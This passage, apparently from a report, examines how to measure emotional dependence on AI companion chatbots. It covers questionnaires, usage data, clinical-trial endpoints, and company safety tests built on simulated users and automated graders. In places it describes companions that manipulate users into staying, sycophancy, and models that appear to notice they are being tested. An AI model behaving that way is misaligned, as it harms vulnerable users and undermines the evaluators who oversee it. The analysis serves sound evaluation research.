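| Failed attempts to cut down | Signs of substance use disorder | Monthly, about the past four weeks | A passing resolution, or a limit that someone else imposed |
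| Distress without access | Withdrawal ratings after the drug stops | Daily, before and during a real break | Grief, returning loneliness, or loss of a useful tool |
| Displaced sleep and human contact | No direct counterpart, though insomnia may appear as an adverse event | Week-long diaries at the start and every month | Exams, a house move, or insomnia that came first |
| Impaired functioning | Signs of substance use disorder | Monthly, for at least three months | Illness or trouble at work that led to the chatbot use |
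| Mental health | Adverse events and symptom scales | At the start, at the end and some months later | A crisis that began before the chatbot use |

### Liking and wanting

Liking is the easiest of these outcomes to measure. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked people in a four-week British trial to rate how engaging and how likeable a chatbot was, from 0 to 100, after each conversation. A separate rating of helpfulness let the team distinguish enjoyment from usefulness. The repeated ratings showed that relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot began 11 points ahead of colder versions on engagingness but were only 4 points ahead by the twentieth session. Keeping only each person's peak score, as drug studies do, might mostly have captured the novelty of the first few days.

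Wanting is harder to measure. Participants in this trial talked to the chatbot every weekday because the study required it, so their coming back isn't evidence that they wanted to. Kirk and colleagues instead asked each week whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, and measured their intentions to seek AI companionship in future. The weekly question was part of a "reliance" score that also covered acting on the chatbot's advice, so someone who only found the advice useful could score highly.

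Investigators could also use the money test from drug research and offer people either another session or a small payment. Someone who turns down five pounds to talk to a companion presumably wants the conversation. The session would have to be for companionship, though, because a freelancer with a deadline might give up five pounds for general access to a chatbot to finish some work.

### Loss of control and its consequences

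A failed attempt to cut down is the most direct evidence of impaired control, the core of the FDA's definition of psychological dependence. Investigators can ask users whether they decided to use the chatbot less, what limit they set and how long they kept to it, and check the answers against usage records. They also need to know how many people tried, because a low number of failures could mean that users have good control or that few of them want to cut down.

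Researchers can best measure distress without access by asking users how they feel during a real break. Kirk and colleagues used a proxy, the sadness people felt each week when their conversations ended. Many questionnaires instead include statements about how the person would feel if the chatbot disappeared. The answers are predictions, and someone who expects to be heartbroken may feel fine within days.

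Questions about sleep and relationships often require users to judge whether chatbots caused their problems. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026), a study of young American chatbot users, includes the statement "I suffer from sleep deprivation due to excessive use of AI chatbots". A person who lies awake worrying and chats to pass the time might agree with this, while someone who chats until two in the morning and blames stress for feeling tired would not. A better method is to have people in randomly assigned groups keep a diary of their sleep and their time with others, without mentioning chatbots, and then compare the groups. The diaries would not fully measure the loss of depth or mutuality in human relationships, which Knox and colleagues also count as a harm, because a person can have dinner with friends as often as before and enjoy it less.

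Functioning can appear to improve while a user's ability declines. Two of the young adults in the American study said that delegating schoolwork had improved their grades, and one also reported learning less. Investigators who measured grades would record that person as doing well. Missed shifts, unfinished work and neglected family duties are more relevant to emotional dependence than output is.

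Mental health matters most to users, but it is the least specific outcome on the list. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the four weeks. Any of these can change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. People who download a companion app in their worst week will often feel better a month later anyway, while people whose depression was already deepening may seem harmed by it. Only a comparison group can separate these changes from the chatbot's effect.

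### How researchers build a dependence questionnaire

Most studies cover several of these outcomes at once with a questionnaire. Researchers write a pool of statements, ask experts to remove the weak ones, and give the rest to a large group of people. They then look at which statements belong together and how consistent the answers are. Finally, they should check whether the scores predict anything important.

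Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, followed most of these steps to create the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI). They interviewed 52 people with emotional ties to a chatbot, 35 of whom described it as a romantic partner. They then used the interviewees' language to write 51 statements, which people rate from 1 to 5. Three experts judged each statement for relevance and clarity, and the team dropped two. The researchers gave the remaining 49 to Chinese chatbot users and kept 673 sets of answers.

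The next step is factor analysis, a way to find groups of statements that people answer similarly. If people who say they would be heartbroken if an update wiped the chatbot's memory also tend to say they get scared when it seems about to leave, the two statements probably reflect the same fear. Chen and colleagues randomly split the 474 users who saw their AI as a confidant, friend, partner or relative into two halves, then used one half to find the groups of statements and the other to check them.

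The final version has 20 statements in four groups of five:

- Emotional realism, such as "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me"
- Separation anxiety, including distress if the AI disappeared or failed to recognise the user
- Emotional investment, such as "I often proactively share my daily life with the AI"
- Romantic intimacy, such as "I enjoy having intimate interactions with the AI"

Sorting the statements into four groups fitted the second half of the sample better than treating them as one group. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want more than 0.90, the four-group model scored 0.919 and the single-group model 0.827. But the team had to remove every reverse-scored statement, such as one that the AI is just a program, because they formed a separate group. A person who tends to agree with statements regardless of their content will therefore get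 a high score.

HAABI scores also rose, as expected, with the closeness of the role people gave their AI. People who called it a tool or assistant averaged 2.23, those who called it a confidant averaged 3.59, and those who called it a friend, partner or relative averaged 4.17. This is weaker support than it looks, since anyone who calls a chatbot their partner is likely to agree with statements about intimacy and care.

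The HAABI measures bonding, and its developers intended it to be neutral about whether a bond is good or bad. None of its 20 statements concerns failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep or neglected work, so a person could be well and still get the highest possible score.

The AI Dependence Scale, or AIDep-22, covers loss of control directly. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, started with 26 statements about study, many of them adapted from questionnaires on phone addiction. They cut four with the help of five experts, asked 30 students to explain how they understood the rest, and then tested the scale on two samples of 400 students at one university. The scale has four parts: emotional dependence, functional dependence (needing AI to complete tasks), cognitive dependence (letting AI do the thinking) and loss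 of control. One of the loss-of-control statements is "I know I shouldn't rely too much on AI, but I can't control myself", and another describes attempts to cut down that never last.

This scale is easy to confuse with a five-item questionnaire that is also called the AI Dependence Scale. Researchers adapted that questionnaire from a smartphone addiction scale, and it appears in *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students*.

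The four-part structure of the AIDep-22 seems sound. It fitted the second sample almost perfectly, at 0.994 on the same index, and *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* reports a good fit of 0.955 in a separate group of students. The total score is more doubtful because some statements in the emotional part describe a benefit, such as "Using AI to assist my studies makes me feel calm and relaxed", and agreeing with them raises the student's dependence score.

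### What reliability can't show

Researchers usually report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 to 1 in ordinary cases and is higher when people answer the statements consistently. The HAABI scored 0.905 and the AIDep-22 scored 0.87, both of which look excellent. When all the statements vary by similar amounts, alpha is approximately

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. With 22 statements, an average correlation of only 0.23 produces an alpha of 0.87. A long questionnaire can therefore be "reliable" even if its statements have little to do with each other. In the AIDep-22, the correlations between the four parts ranged from 0.21 to 0.26, so a student who can't stop using AI and a student who finds it soothing could easily have the same total. Researchers interested in loss of control should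 report that part separately.

Consistent answers also don't show that a questionnaire measures dependence. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* reports that its own Chinese version of another scale had no formal independent back-translation, and warns that reliability in its sample could not establish that the adapted scale was valid.

The most important test is whether high scorers later come to more harm than low scorers who were equally lonely and depressed at the start. The HAABI and AIDep-22 studies could not test this because each person answered only once. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* used a more suitable design, measuring AI dependence with eight questions at the start and tracking engagement at work over a year. Researchers could use the same design for emotional dependence, measuring failed attempts to cut down,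 lost friendships and depression as the later outcomes.

### Cut-off scores and users' own accounts

Wu and colleagues classify an average AIDep-22 score of 3.5 or more as high dependence. They chose this cut-off without checking it against any outside measure of harm. Their 800 students averaged 3.94, with a standard deviation of 0.39, so if the scores followed a normal curve, about 87% of the students would count as highly dependent. Yet 85% of them used AI no more than four times a week, and 11% used it rarely or never, so the cut-off is probably too low.

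The American study had the opposite problem. In summer 2025, Milton and colleagues surveyed 290 people aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but their overall scores still fell on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale in the survey. At least half of the 74 gave the lowest possible answer when asked whether they were emotionally dependent, had tried and failed to cut down, had lost sleep or had damaged their relationships. A cut-off at the middle of these scales would miss most of the people who called themselves dependent.

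The researchers conclude that existing scales don't match users' experience, but another possible explanation is that participants meant something different by "dependent" from what the scales measure. They described using chatbots constantly, saving effort and handing over their thinking, and only five of the 74 used them for companionship. The survey even gave the example of people being "dependent" on glasses, to avoid implying that dependence is always bad. A programmer who has only stopped writing code unaided should score low on a questionnaire about emotional dependence.

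Still, a few accounts were clearly emotional. One participant felt a need to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious. This person might well reject an extreme statement about being unable to bear losing access, and even if they agreed with it, their answer would not show up in a group median.

The Chinese and American studies used different scales in different countries, so the reason for the contrast is unclear. Still, it would be unwise to apply one group's cut-off to the other. To set a cut-off properly, researchers would compare scores with an independent assessment, such as an interview by a clinician who hasn't seen the scores, or with later harm.

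Researchers would also need to allow for dependence being rare. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 users are dependent, and that a cut-off flags 32 of them and 10% of everyone else. It would flag 128 people, 96 of whom are not dependent, and the estimated rate would be 12.8% when the true rate is 4%.

### Why usage time is a weak surrogate

There is weak evidence that minutes of use can replace a questionnaire, though companies already record them, along with messages and retention (whether users keep coming back). In the American study, the correlation between feeling dependent and the length of a typical session was only 0.17. Total scores on the AIDep-22 had a correlation of 0.12 with duration of use. HAABI scores had a correlation of 0.27 with daily time, but 0.44 with the share of conversations that were emotional.

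Frequency of use seems more informative. Milton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between how often people used a chatbot and feeling dependent. Users who described themselves as dependent typically opened a chatbot several times a day, while other users typically did so several times a week. All of these figures rely on people's own estimates of their use. Frequent use could also cause dependence, result from it, or be part of what people mean by the word.

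People who spend the same total time with a chatbot can use it very differently. In an invented example, Maya and Tom each use the same companion app for seven hours a week. Maya writes a long fantasy story with it, for three and a half hours on Saturday and the same on Sunday. Tom opens it about twelve times a day, for five minutes at a time, whenever he feels anxious.

After two months, Maya spends a week on holiday without the app and barely thinks about it. She sleeps as well as before and sees her friends as often. Tom has tried three times to stop using the app after midnight, and each time he was doing it again within days. He sleeps six hours a night, down from seven and a half, and has stopped going to his sister's for dinner. Their weekly minutes and retention are identical, and Maya may well send more messages.

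Some laws would warn the wrong person. Milton and colleagues note that rules in California and New York require a warning after three hours with a companion chatbot. Under those rules, Maya would get a warning every weekend but Tom never would. The researchers don't think their results are enough to justify changing the rules, but they suggest that lawmakers also consider how often people use chatbots.

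Even a strong correlation would not make minutes of use a good surrogate endpoint, because a surrogate has to change in step with the real outcome when the product changes. If the company made the app's replies shorter, a user who loses sleep to the app might spend a third fewer minutes on it but open it just as often and sleep just as badly. Retention has a similar flaw, because it falls when a user deletes the app after it has damaged a marriage and rises when a user keeps it for harmless fun.

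Companies also have a reason to increase these numbers. Knox and colleagues list engagement targets among the possible causes of harmful traits in AI companions, and cite XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot, as a product optimised for engagement. High engagement alone doesn't show a company whether its users are satisfied or struggling to stop. Usage records are still worth collecting as a measure of exposure, particularly when they include the time of day and the number of separate visits.

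### Reliance and overreliance

A conversation record contains more than a usage log, but researchers still have to tell ordinary use from harmful use. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a study of companion chats, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, which they don't consider a problem in itself. They call it overreliance when it is compulsive, excludes other people or weakens the user's autonomy. They treat relational harm, meaning bad consequences of the relationship with the AI, separately.

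The team applied these distinctions to 114 records donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after removing records that were purely role-played stories. Three to five people read each record, looking for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of the records, though in only 9.8% of the users' turns, and found harm in 10.5% of the records (12). Treating the behaviours as proof of harm would have overestimated the number of harmful records sixfold.

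The figure of 63.2% also depends on a broad list of behaviours. The most common was treating the chatbot as a real companion, as when one user asked for a story about the chatbot's "life as a spy". Sharing private details and feeling less alone also counted. Much of this is normal use of a companion app, and Nguyen and colleagues say that no single behaviour establishes dependence. More worrying behaviours were rare. In five records, users said they had no need to talk to other people, and the readers found compulsive return only once.

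The harm figure could be too low, because a transcript includes only what the user typed. Tom's lost sleep would not appear unless he mentioned it. Most of the histories were also short. Among the 63 people with usable dates in their records, the median history covered about a tenth of a day, which left little time for slow-onset harm to appear.

Nguyen and colleagues found that harms often occurred alongside the overreliance behaviours, but this is partly because of how they defined the two. "Emotional dependence" is on the list of behaviours, while "dependency" and "attachment" are on the list of harms and account for 24 of the 117 instances of harm. To find out which behaviours lead to harm, researchers would need to remove these overlapping categories and follow people for longer. Separating behaviours from harms is still useful for a trial, because investigators can record how someone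 uses a chatbot and then measure whether the person's life got worse.

### Counting benefits beside harms

Some people feel better after talking to a chatbot, and a study that measured only harm would miss this. One woman whose record contained several harms also thanked her chatbot for comfort and relief. In the HAABI study, people with stronger bonds reported more "AI-related flourishing" (correlation 0.53). That measure consisted of statements about how interacting with the AI made people feel, so it may partly reflect fondness for the chatbot and is weak evidence that their lives were going better.

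Researchers can specify a benefit in advance as well as a harm. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a trial whose primary outcome was distress about a breakup seven days after a single chatbot session. The investigators registered this outcome before the trial and planned to recruit 220 people, enough for a good chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect. They treated a one-month follow-up questionnaire as exploratory. A study of dependence could specify relief from loneliness in the same way, but it would need to last longer because dependence has no time to develop in a single session.

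The breakup trial compared the chatbot with assessment alone, which can show whether a chatbot is better than nothing. To measure harm as Knox and colleagues define it, a trial would also need to compare the chatbot with a more responsibly designed companion. A trial would need both comparisons to detect a companion that relieves loneliness compared with no chatbot but causes dependence that a better design would have avoided.

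Investigators should not combine benefits and harms into one average. If 90 of 100 users feel slightly less lonely and ten lose control of their use, the average loneliness score improves but doesn't show the harm to those ten. Some or all of the ten may also feel less lonely, since relief gives people a good reason to come back. A report is more informative if it gives, for each group, the number of people who felt less lonely, the number who lost control of their use and the number who did both.

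### Choosing a primary endpoint

A defensible primary endpoint would measure harm to the user, because liking a chatbot or feeling attached to it can be harmless. Investigators would have to define that harm and the largest increase they would accept before the study begins, then follow users long enough for slow-onset harm to appear.

Researchers should also include in their analysis everyone they assigned to each chatbot, even people who never tried to cut down. If one chatbot makes more people want to quit, the people who try to quit it will differ from those who try to quit the other, so comparing failure rates only among people who tried would be unfair.

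Failed attempts to cut down, combined with a loss elsewhere in life, come closest to meeting these requirements. For example, investigators could define a case as someone who set a limit on their use in the past four weeks, broke it within days, and had also lost sleep, human contact or work time since the start of the study. They could check the limit and the breach against usage records and the losses against diaries, without having to judge whether the chatbot caused the losses. Twelve weeks of follow-up would be a reasonable minimum, though no study has yet established how long is enough.

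The main drawback is that such cases may be rare. If 2% of people using one chatbot and 4% of those using another met the definition, a trial would need about 1,140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distress during a planned break is the next best outcome and would need fewer people, because every participant can give a daily score. But it would also count people who simply miss a companion, so it would work better as a secondary endpoint. The AIDep-22's loss-of-control score could be another secondary endpoint, once someone has shown that it predicts later harm.

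## Testing the model alone, and why slow harms escape such tests

A trial that follows more than two thousand people for twelve weeks is too slow for a product that changes every month or two. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's everyday model on 24 June 2026 and began replacing it on 6 August, when a twelve-week trial of the June version would have been about half finished. Companies therefore do much of their testing before release, on the model alone, without real users. These tests are quick and can show how a chatbot replies to someone who seems dependent on it. It is harder to tell whether they can show that the chatbot makes people dependent.

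### How a test works

Suppose a tester wants to know how a chatbot treats someone who is withdrawing from other people. The tester begins with a scenario in which a woman called Dana has cancelled dinner with her sister for the third week running because she would rather talk to the chatbot.

In a red-team test, a person or a program plays Dana and tries to provoke a bad reply. In a simple benchmark, the tester writes her messages in advance and sends the same words to every model. This makes the comparison fair, but if the chatbot asks why Dana cancelled, the script just goes on to its next line. A simulated user, a language model that plays Dana from a description of her history and mood, can answer the question. But its conversations with two chatbots soon diverge, so the chatbots no longer face an identical test.

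After the chatbot replies, a grader compares the reply with a rubric, a written list of what counts as good or bad. The grader is usually another language model because few testers can afford to have clinicians read thousands of conversations. The rubric for Dana's conversation might fail any reply that encourages her to prefer the chatbot to her sister, describes the chatbot as hurt when she leaves, or presses her to stay. The score is the share of replies that pass.

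Whether a reply passes depends on the rubric. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a reply the company considers good, addressed to a user who prefers talking to AIs. The chatbot says it is there to add to what people give the user and can't replace them. It also offers, "I can be here anytime you want to think out loud", and ends with a question that invites another message. The reply might fail a stricter rubric because it promises constant availability or prolongs the conversation. To choose between the two rubrics, researchers would need to know which kind of reply leaves users better off a month later.

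*INTIMA*, a benchmark of companionship behaviour (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), uses a rubric closer to the stricter kind. It has 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours, and classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all the models tested, including old versions of Claude and Gemma. A reply that reinforces companionship isn't necessarily harmful, so this result describes the models' style and doesn't measure how many users they hurt.

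### OpenAI's emotional-reliance scores

OpenAI made emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing in October 2025. It looked for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This definition resembles emotional dependence but leaves out difficulty in cutting down use. On more than 1,000 hard conversations, an automated grader found the updated GPT-5 97.6% compliant with OpenAI's standards, against 50.7% for the August version (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025).

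The new model clearly did better on these conversations, but the size of the gap depends partly on how OpenAI chose them. The company built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. For example, an old and a new model could be equally good, each failing 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, with 30 failures in common. If a tester keeps only the 100 conversations that the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one 70%. OpenAI's selection was evidently less extreme, since the August model passed half the test, but some of the improvement could still come from how the conversations were selected.

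OpenAI uses the same detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour to train its models and to track their performance. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has learned the guide, but weaker evidence that the guide describes what protects users.

Clinicians found a smaller improvement, though against a different baseline. Among 507 responses they reviewed for emotional reliance, the new GPT-5 produced 42% fewer undesired answers than the older GPT-4o. If the clinicians had faulted only 2.4% of the new model's answers, as the automated grader did, GPT-4o's failure rate would have been about 4%, which seems low for conversations chosen to be difficult. The clinicians were probably stricter than the grader, although the two sets of conversations may also have differed.

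By August 2026 OpenAI was also testing with simulated users. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card, which is the safety document a company publishes with a model, describes adversarial simulated users who adapt their messages to the model's replies, so that problems can emerge over a long exchange. The card also includes a separate test of difficult conversations for users under 18, for whom OpenAI sets stricter limits. With these users, the model should not engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for human relationships.

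| Model | Emotional reliance, simulated users | Emotional reliance, under-18 test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.965 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.988 | 0.944 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.989 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.961 | 0.921 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.965 | 0.927 |

The scores rose with the May update and fell back in August, when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the June model. None of these scores should be compared with the 0.976 from October 2025, because OpenAI has since changed the type of test and warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

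### What "not_unsafe" counts

OpenAI calls the measure behind these scores "not_unsafe". In its standard tests, the grader checks whether the model's final reply breaks the company's policy. In tests with simulated users, the grader checks every reply, and the score is the share of replies that comply. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 0.961 therefore means that 3.9% of its replies broke the policy, up from 1.1% for the June update.

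The share of conversations with a violation could be very different from the share of replies. Suppose every conversation contains 20 replies. If every reply in the affected conversations were bad, 3.9% of conversations would be affected. If each affected conversation contained exactly one bad reply, the figure would be 78%. If violations occurred at random, it would be about 55%. These cases call for different remedies, but all three would produce the same published score.

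A reply can also pass without being good for the user. If Dana says she has nobody else to talk to and the chatbot gives her a cold refusal, the reply might not break any rule on emotional reliance. OpenAI measures helpfulness with other tests, but a reader who sees only the score of 0.961 might assume that 96% of the replies were good for the user.

OpenAI describes the August model as largely comparable to the June one, apart from a statistically significant decline in its self-harm score, from 0.967 to 0.901. It found no significant difference in emotional reliance, even though the rate of violations more than tripled. By a rough calculation, about 240 independent messages per model would have made a gap of that size significant. So either the test was small, or messages within a conversation were so alike that they added little information. As with the invented sedative earlier, the result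 doesn't show that the two models are equivalent.

OpenAI also compared the models in live online experiments, which showed no increase in undesirable responses for emotional reliance, mental health or self-harm, even though performance on self-harm had declined in the offline test. The company acknowledged "disparities between our offline evaluations and online testing" and said it would investigate them.

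The disagreement has several possible explanations. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so they may have exposed failures that real users seldom trigger. The live product may also have benefited from safeguards outside the model, which OpenAI leaves out of its standard offline tests. It is also possible that the relevant conversations are so rare and hard to detect that the online experiment missed a real increase. Both kinds of test measured replies, so they would not have shown whether users became more dependent even if they had agreed perfectly.

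### The newer system cards

OpenAI kept the simulated-user test for its next generation of models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) renamed the measure "safe" but still defined it as the share of the model's messages that don't violate policy. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, both with simulated users and in the under-18 test. In the simulated-user test, the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no statistically significant difference from their predecessors.

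The October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers the simulated-user tests and a new benchmark, MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI says in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that most earlier tests focused on emergencies and left a gap in more ordinary conversations, such as those about everyday stress or a difficult relationship. That gap matters because dependence can develop through ordinary conversations. OpenAI's newest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), covers biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, among other subjects.

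Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, groups user wellbeing with other safety tests in its summaries. Its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the results on usage policy, wellbeing and bias as mixed compared with Mythos 5. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8 on a similar set of tests. In a post about wellbeing, Anthropic concentrated on suicide and self-harm, and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy could encourage dependence by making a chatbot more pleasant to talk to than a frank friend, but a frank chatbot could also become someone's only confidant. None of these headline results measures emotional dependence separately, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's scores.

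### How far to trust the graders

OpenAI found that its clinicians reached the same conclusion about a reply 71% to 77% of the time, across emotional reliance, mental health and suicide. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two clinicians each approved 70% of replies at random, they would agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The observed agreement of 74% would then give a kappa of only 0.38, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The real kappa depends on how often the clinicians approved replies, which OpenAI did not report with these figures.

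Disagreement between experts limits how closely an automated grader trained to imitate them can match their judgments. When two clinicians disagree about whether a reply is acceptable, the grader can match only one of them. If they disagree about a quarter of replies, the grader's average agreement with the two can't exceed 87.5%. A compliance score of 97% therefore measures compliance with one reading of the rubric, and some competent clinicians would read the rubric differently.

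Testers can reduce the noise by asking several experts and taking the majority view. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues compared an automated judge with majority expert ratings and found agreement in 83.3% of the cases reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667. This doesn't show that the judge was more reliable than OpenAI's clinicians, because a majority rating evens out differences between individual experts, and ImpactBench covers subjects such as privacy and creativity, on which experts may agree more easily.

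Random mistakes by a grader tend to blur the difference between two chatbots, and a larger test can partly correct for them. A consistent bias is more harmful because a larger test doesn't reduce it. If the grader rewards every mention of friends and family, a company could raise its score by adding the same sentence about calling a friend to every reply. Dana might stop noticing the sentence by the second evening. Human reviewers could catch this if they read whole conversations, but they might miss it if they saw one reply at a time.

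### Simulated crises and real conversations

Most large simulated tests so far concern crises or broad wellbeing. They cover dependence as one subject among many, if at all, but still offer lessons for measuring it.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) introduced SIM-VAIL in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*. They paired nine chatbots with 30 simulated users, each with a particular psychiatric vulnerability and a particular aim. An automated judge rated the replies on 13 kinds of risk over 810 conversations. Unlike INTIMA, which tests replies to single emotional messages, this design can show how a chatbot's replies change over a conversation. Risk tended to accumulate over several turns, and newer models did better. Replies that would generally seem supportive could be harmful when they reinforced the particular user's problem. Reassurance, for instance, can help most worried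 people but may maintain the worry of someone who seeks it compulsively.

Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a much larger test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 variants of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots for mental health support. Newer models had improved greatly at responding to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as role-play about suicide. Dependence is usually even less clear-cut. The same goodnight message, sent to a companion every evening, may come from someone with a harmless habit or from someone who cannot sleep without sending it.

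ImpactBench covers more behaviours but tests each one only a few times. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues drew 809 measures of behaviour from 26 benchmarks and ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, an average of six conversations per model for each measure. If a model behaved badly in one conversation out of ten, six conversations would miss the problem about half the time. The totals are more reliable than the results for individual measures. Models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1%, and they differed far more in avoiding harm than in being helpful. A chatbot can give Dana excellent emotional support and also encourage her to stay home with it, so testers need to score the two separately.

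In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues compared test results with real use. They repeated four published safety tests on a general-purpose model and on a chatbot built for mental health support. The tests covered suicide risk, harmful content, refusals and attempts to get round safeguards. The team then audited more than 20,000 real conversations with the mental health chatbot, using an automated judge to flag conversations for clinicians to review. Failures on suicide and self-harm were far more common in the tests than in real use. The clinicians found three mentions of self-harm that had not triggered an intervention, and no case of suicide risk that had gone without crisis resources.

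Those three cases are a minimum, because clinicians reviewed only what the automated judge had flagged. The audit also looked for an event that can appear in a single conversation. A reviewer reading one session can see that a user mentioned self-harm and received no help, but not that it was the user's fourth session since midnight or that the user had promised to stop last week. To audit for dependence in an equivalent way, reviewers would need to link each person's conversations over time and, ideally, ask the person what else had changed.

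### Why slow-onset harm can escape a model test

A model test measures what a chatbot writes, so it can miss dependence, which is a change in the user. A grader could approve every reply to Tom, the invented user who opened his app twelve times a day, without learning that he had lost sleep. Two companion chatbots with the same score could therefore affect their users very differently.

Still, the company controls the replies, and some are objectionable before anyone knows their long-term effect. A companion that says it is frightened whenever the user tries to leave is manipulating the user on the first evening. Drug companies also rely on indirect evidence, but pharmacologists have compared drug-liking scores with later reports of abuse and know roughly how much weight to give the scores. Chatbot testers would similarly need to compare several chatbots' scores with outcomes for their users.

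#### Simulated users have no habits

A simulated user can write that it can't sleep without the chatbot, but it has no sleep, family or job for the chatbot to affect. If its instructions describe a lonely person who becomes more attached each day, it will probably write increasingly attached messages, and the tester will have measured only the effect of the instructions. If the instructions leave the outcome open, the language model will draw on what it has learned about how such people write. Some of that may come from dramatic stories on the internet, where people with a quiet habit seldom post about it.

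Longer simulations can help with part of this problem. A tester could give a simulated Dana a calendar, a sister who sends invitations and a record of her past conversations, then run sixty simulated days in an afternoon. This can show whether, on the fortieth day, the chatbot still encourages her to accept an invitation or has begun to act as her main companion. OpenAI has already tested whether safe behaviour holds up in long conversations about self-harm, and estimated in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. Neither test could show whether a real person in Dana's position would go to dinner.

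The tested model may also detect that the user is artificial. When OpenAI simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic from several models. These figures may not apply to companionship, which is very different from coding, but a chatbot that detects a test might be more careful with a simulated Dana than with a real one. To address this problem when comparing GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI separately analysed the tasks in which no model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and the result barely changed. Testers of emotional dependence could run the same check, though it would miss a model that detected the test without mentioning it in writing.

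#### Acceptable replies can add up to harm

Suppose Tom writes to his AI companion at eleven each night because he is anxious about work. The companion listens, suggests a breathing exercise and wishes him a good night. A clinician would approve of any one of these conversations. After sixty nights, though, Tom has stopped calling his friend and has never learned to calm himself without help. Graders who assess each conversation separately would still be right to pass all sixty, so the companion would score 100%.

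The same sixty conversations might have helped someone else. A person who still rang the friend, and who found after a fortnight that the exercise worked without the chatbot, would have had sixty pleasant evenings and less anxiety. The difference lies in the rest of the person's life, so a stricter rubric for individual replies would flag Tom's case only by also penalising conversations that help other people.

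Testers could have a grader read the whole history of sixty nights. It could count how often the companion had asked about Tom's friends, and check whether it noticed that he wrote at the same time every night and whether it ever helped him manage alone. SIM-VAIL's finding that risk builds over several turns suggests that longer records reveal more than single replies. But a grader can't determine from the record how many nights are too many. To set a limit, researchers would have to follow real people and see when the pattern began to predict lost sleep or failed attempts to cut down.

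#### The tested product may differ from the one people use

Many outside testers reach a model through an API, a connection for software developers, but people usually use an app, where the company may add its own instructions, a memory of earlier conversations and extra safeguards. Anthropic found that the safety instructions it adds on claude.ai improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Transluce got special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how the APIs that most testers use differ from the apps.

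Memory also lets a chatbot adapt to each user over time, so a test that starts every conversation with an empty memory covers only the first day of use, before dependence has had time to develop.

This objection is the easiest to meet. Testers can give a chatbot an invented history and run the same test with its memory on and off. They can also repeat the test for every update, which would be impossible with a twelve-week trial. OpenAI's scores from May to August show how useful this could be, since a company might use a change in the score to decide which update to study in people first. But repeating the test can't establish the effect of using several versions in succession, as most long-term users will have done.

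#### Hard cases give no population rate

OpenAI warns in its cards that error rates on its difficult tests don't represent average traffic. To estimate how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use, a researcher needs to know how common each kind of conversation is:

overall failure rate = sum over all kinds of conversation (share of traffic × failure rate for that kind)

Suppose a chatbot fails in 4% of hard conversations about reliance, as measured in a test, and in 0.1% of all others. Its overall failure rate also depends on how common hard conversations are, which the test can't measure. If they make up one in a thousand conversations, the overall rate is about 0.104%. If they make up one in twenty, it is about 0.3%.

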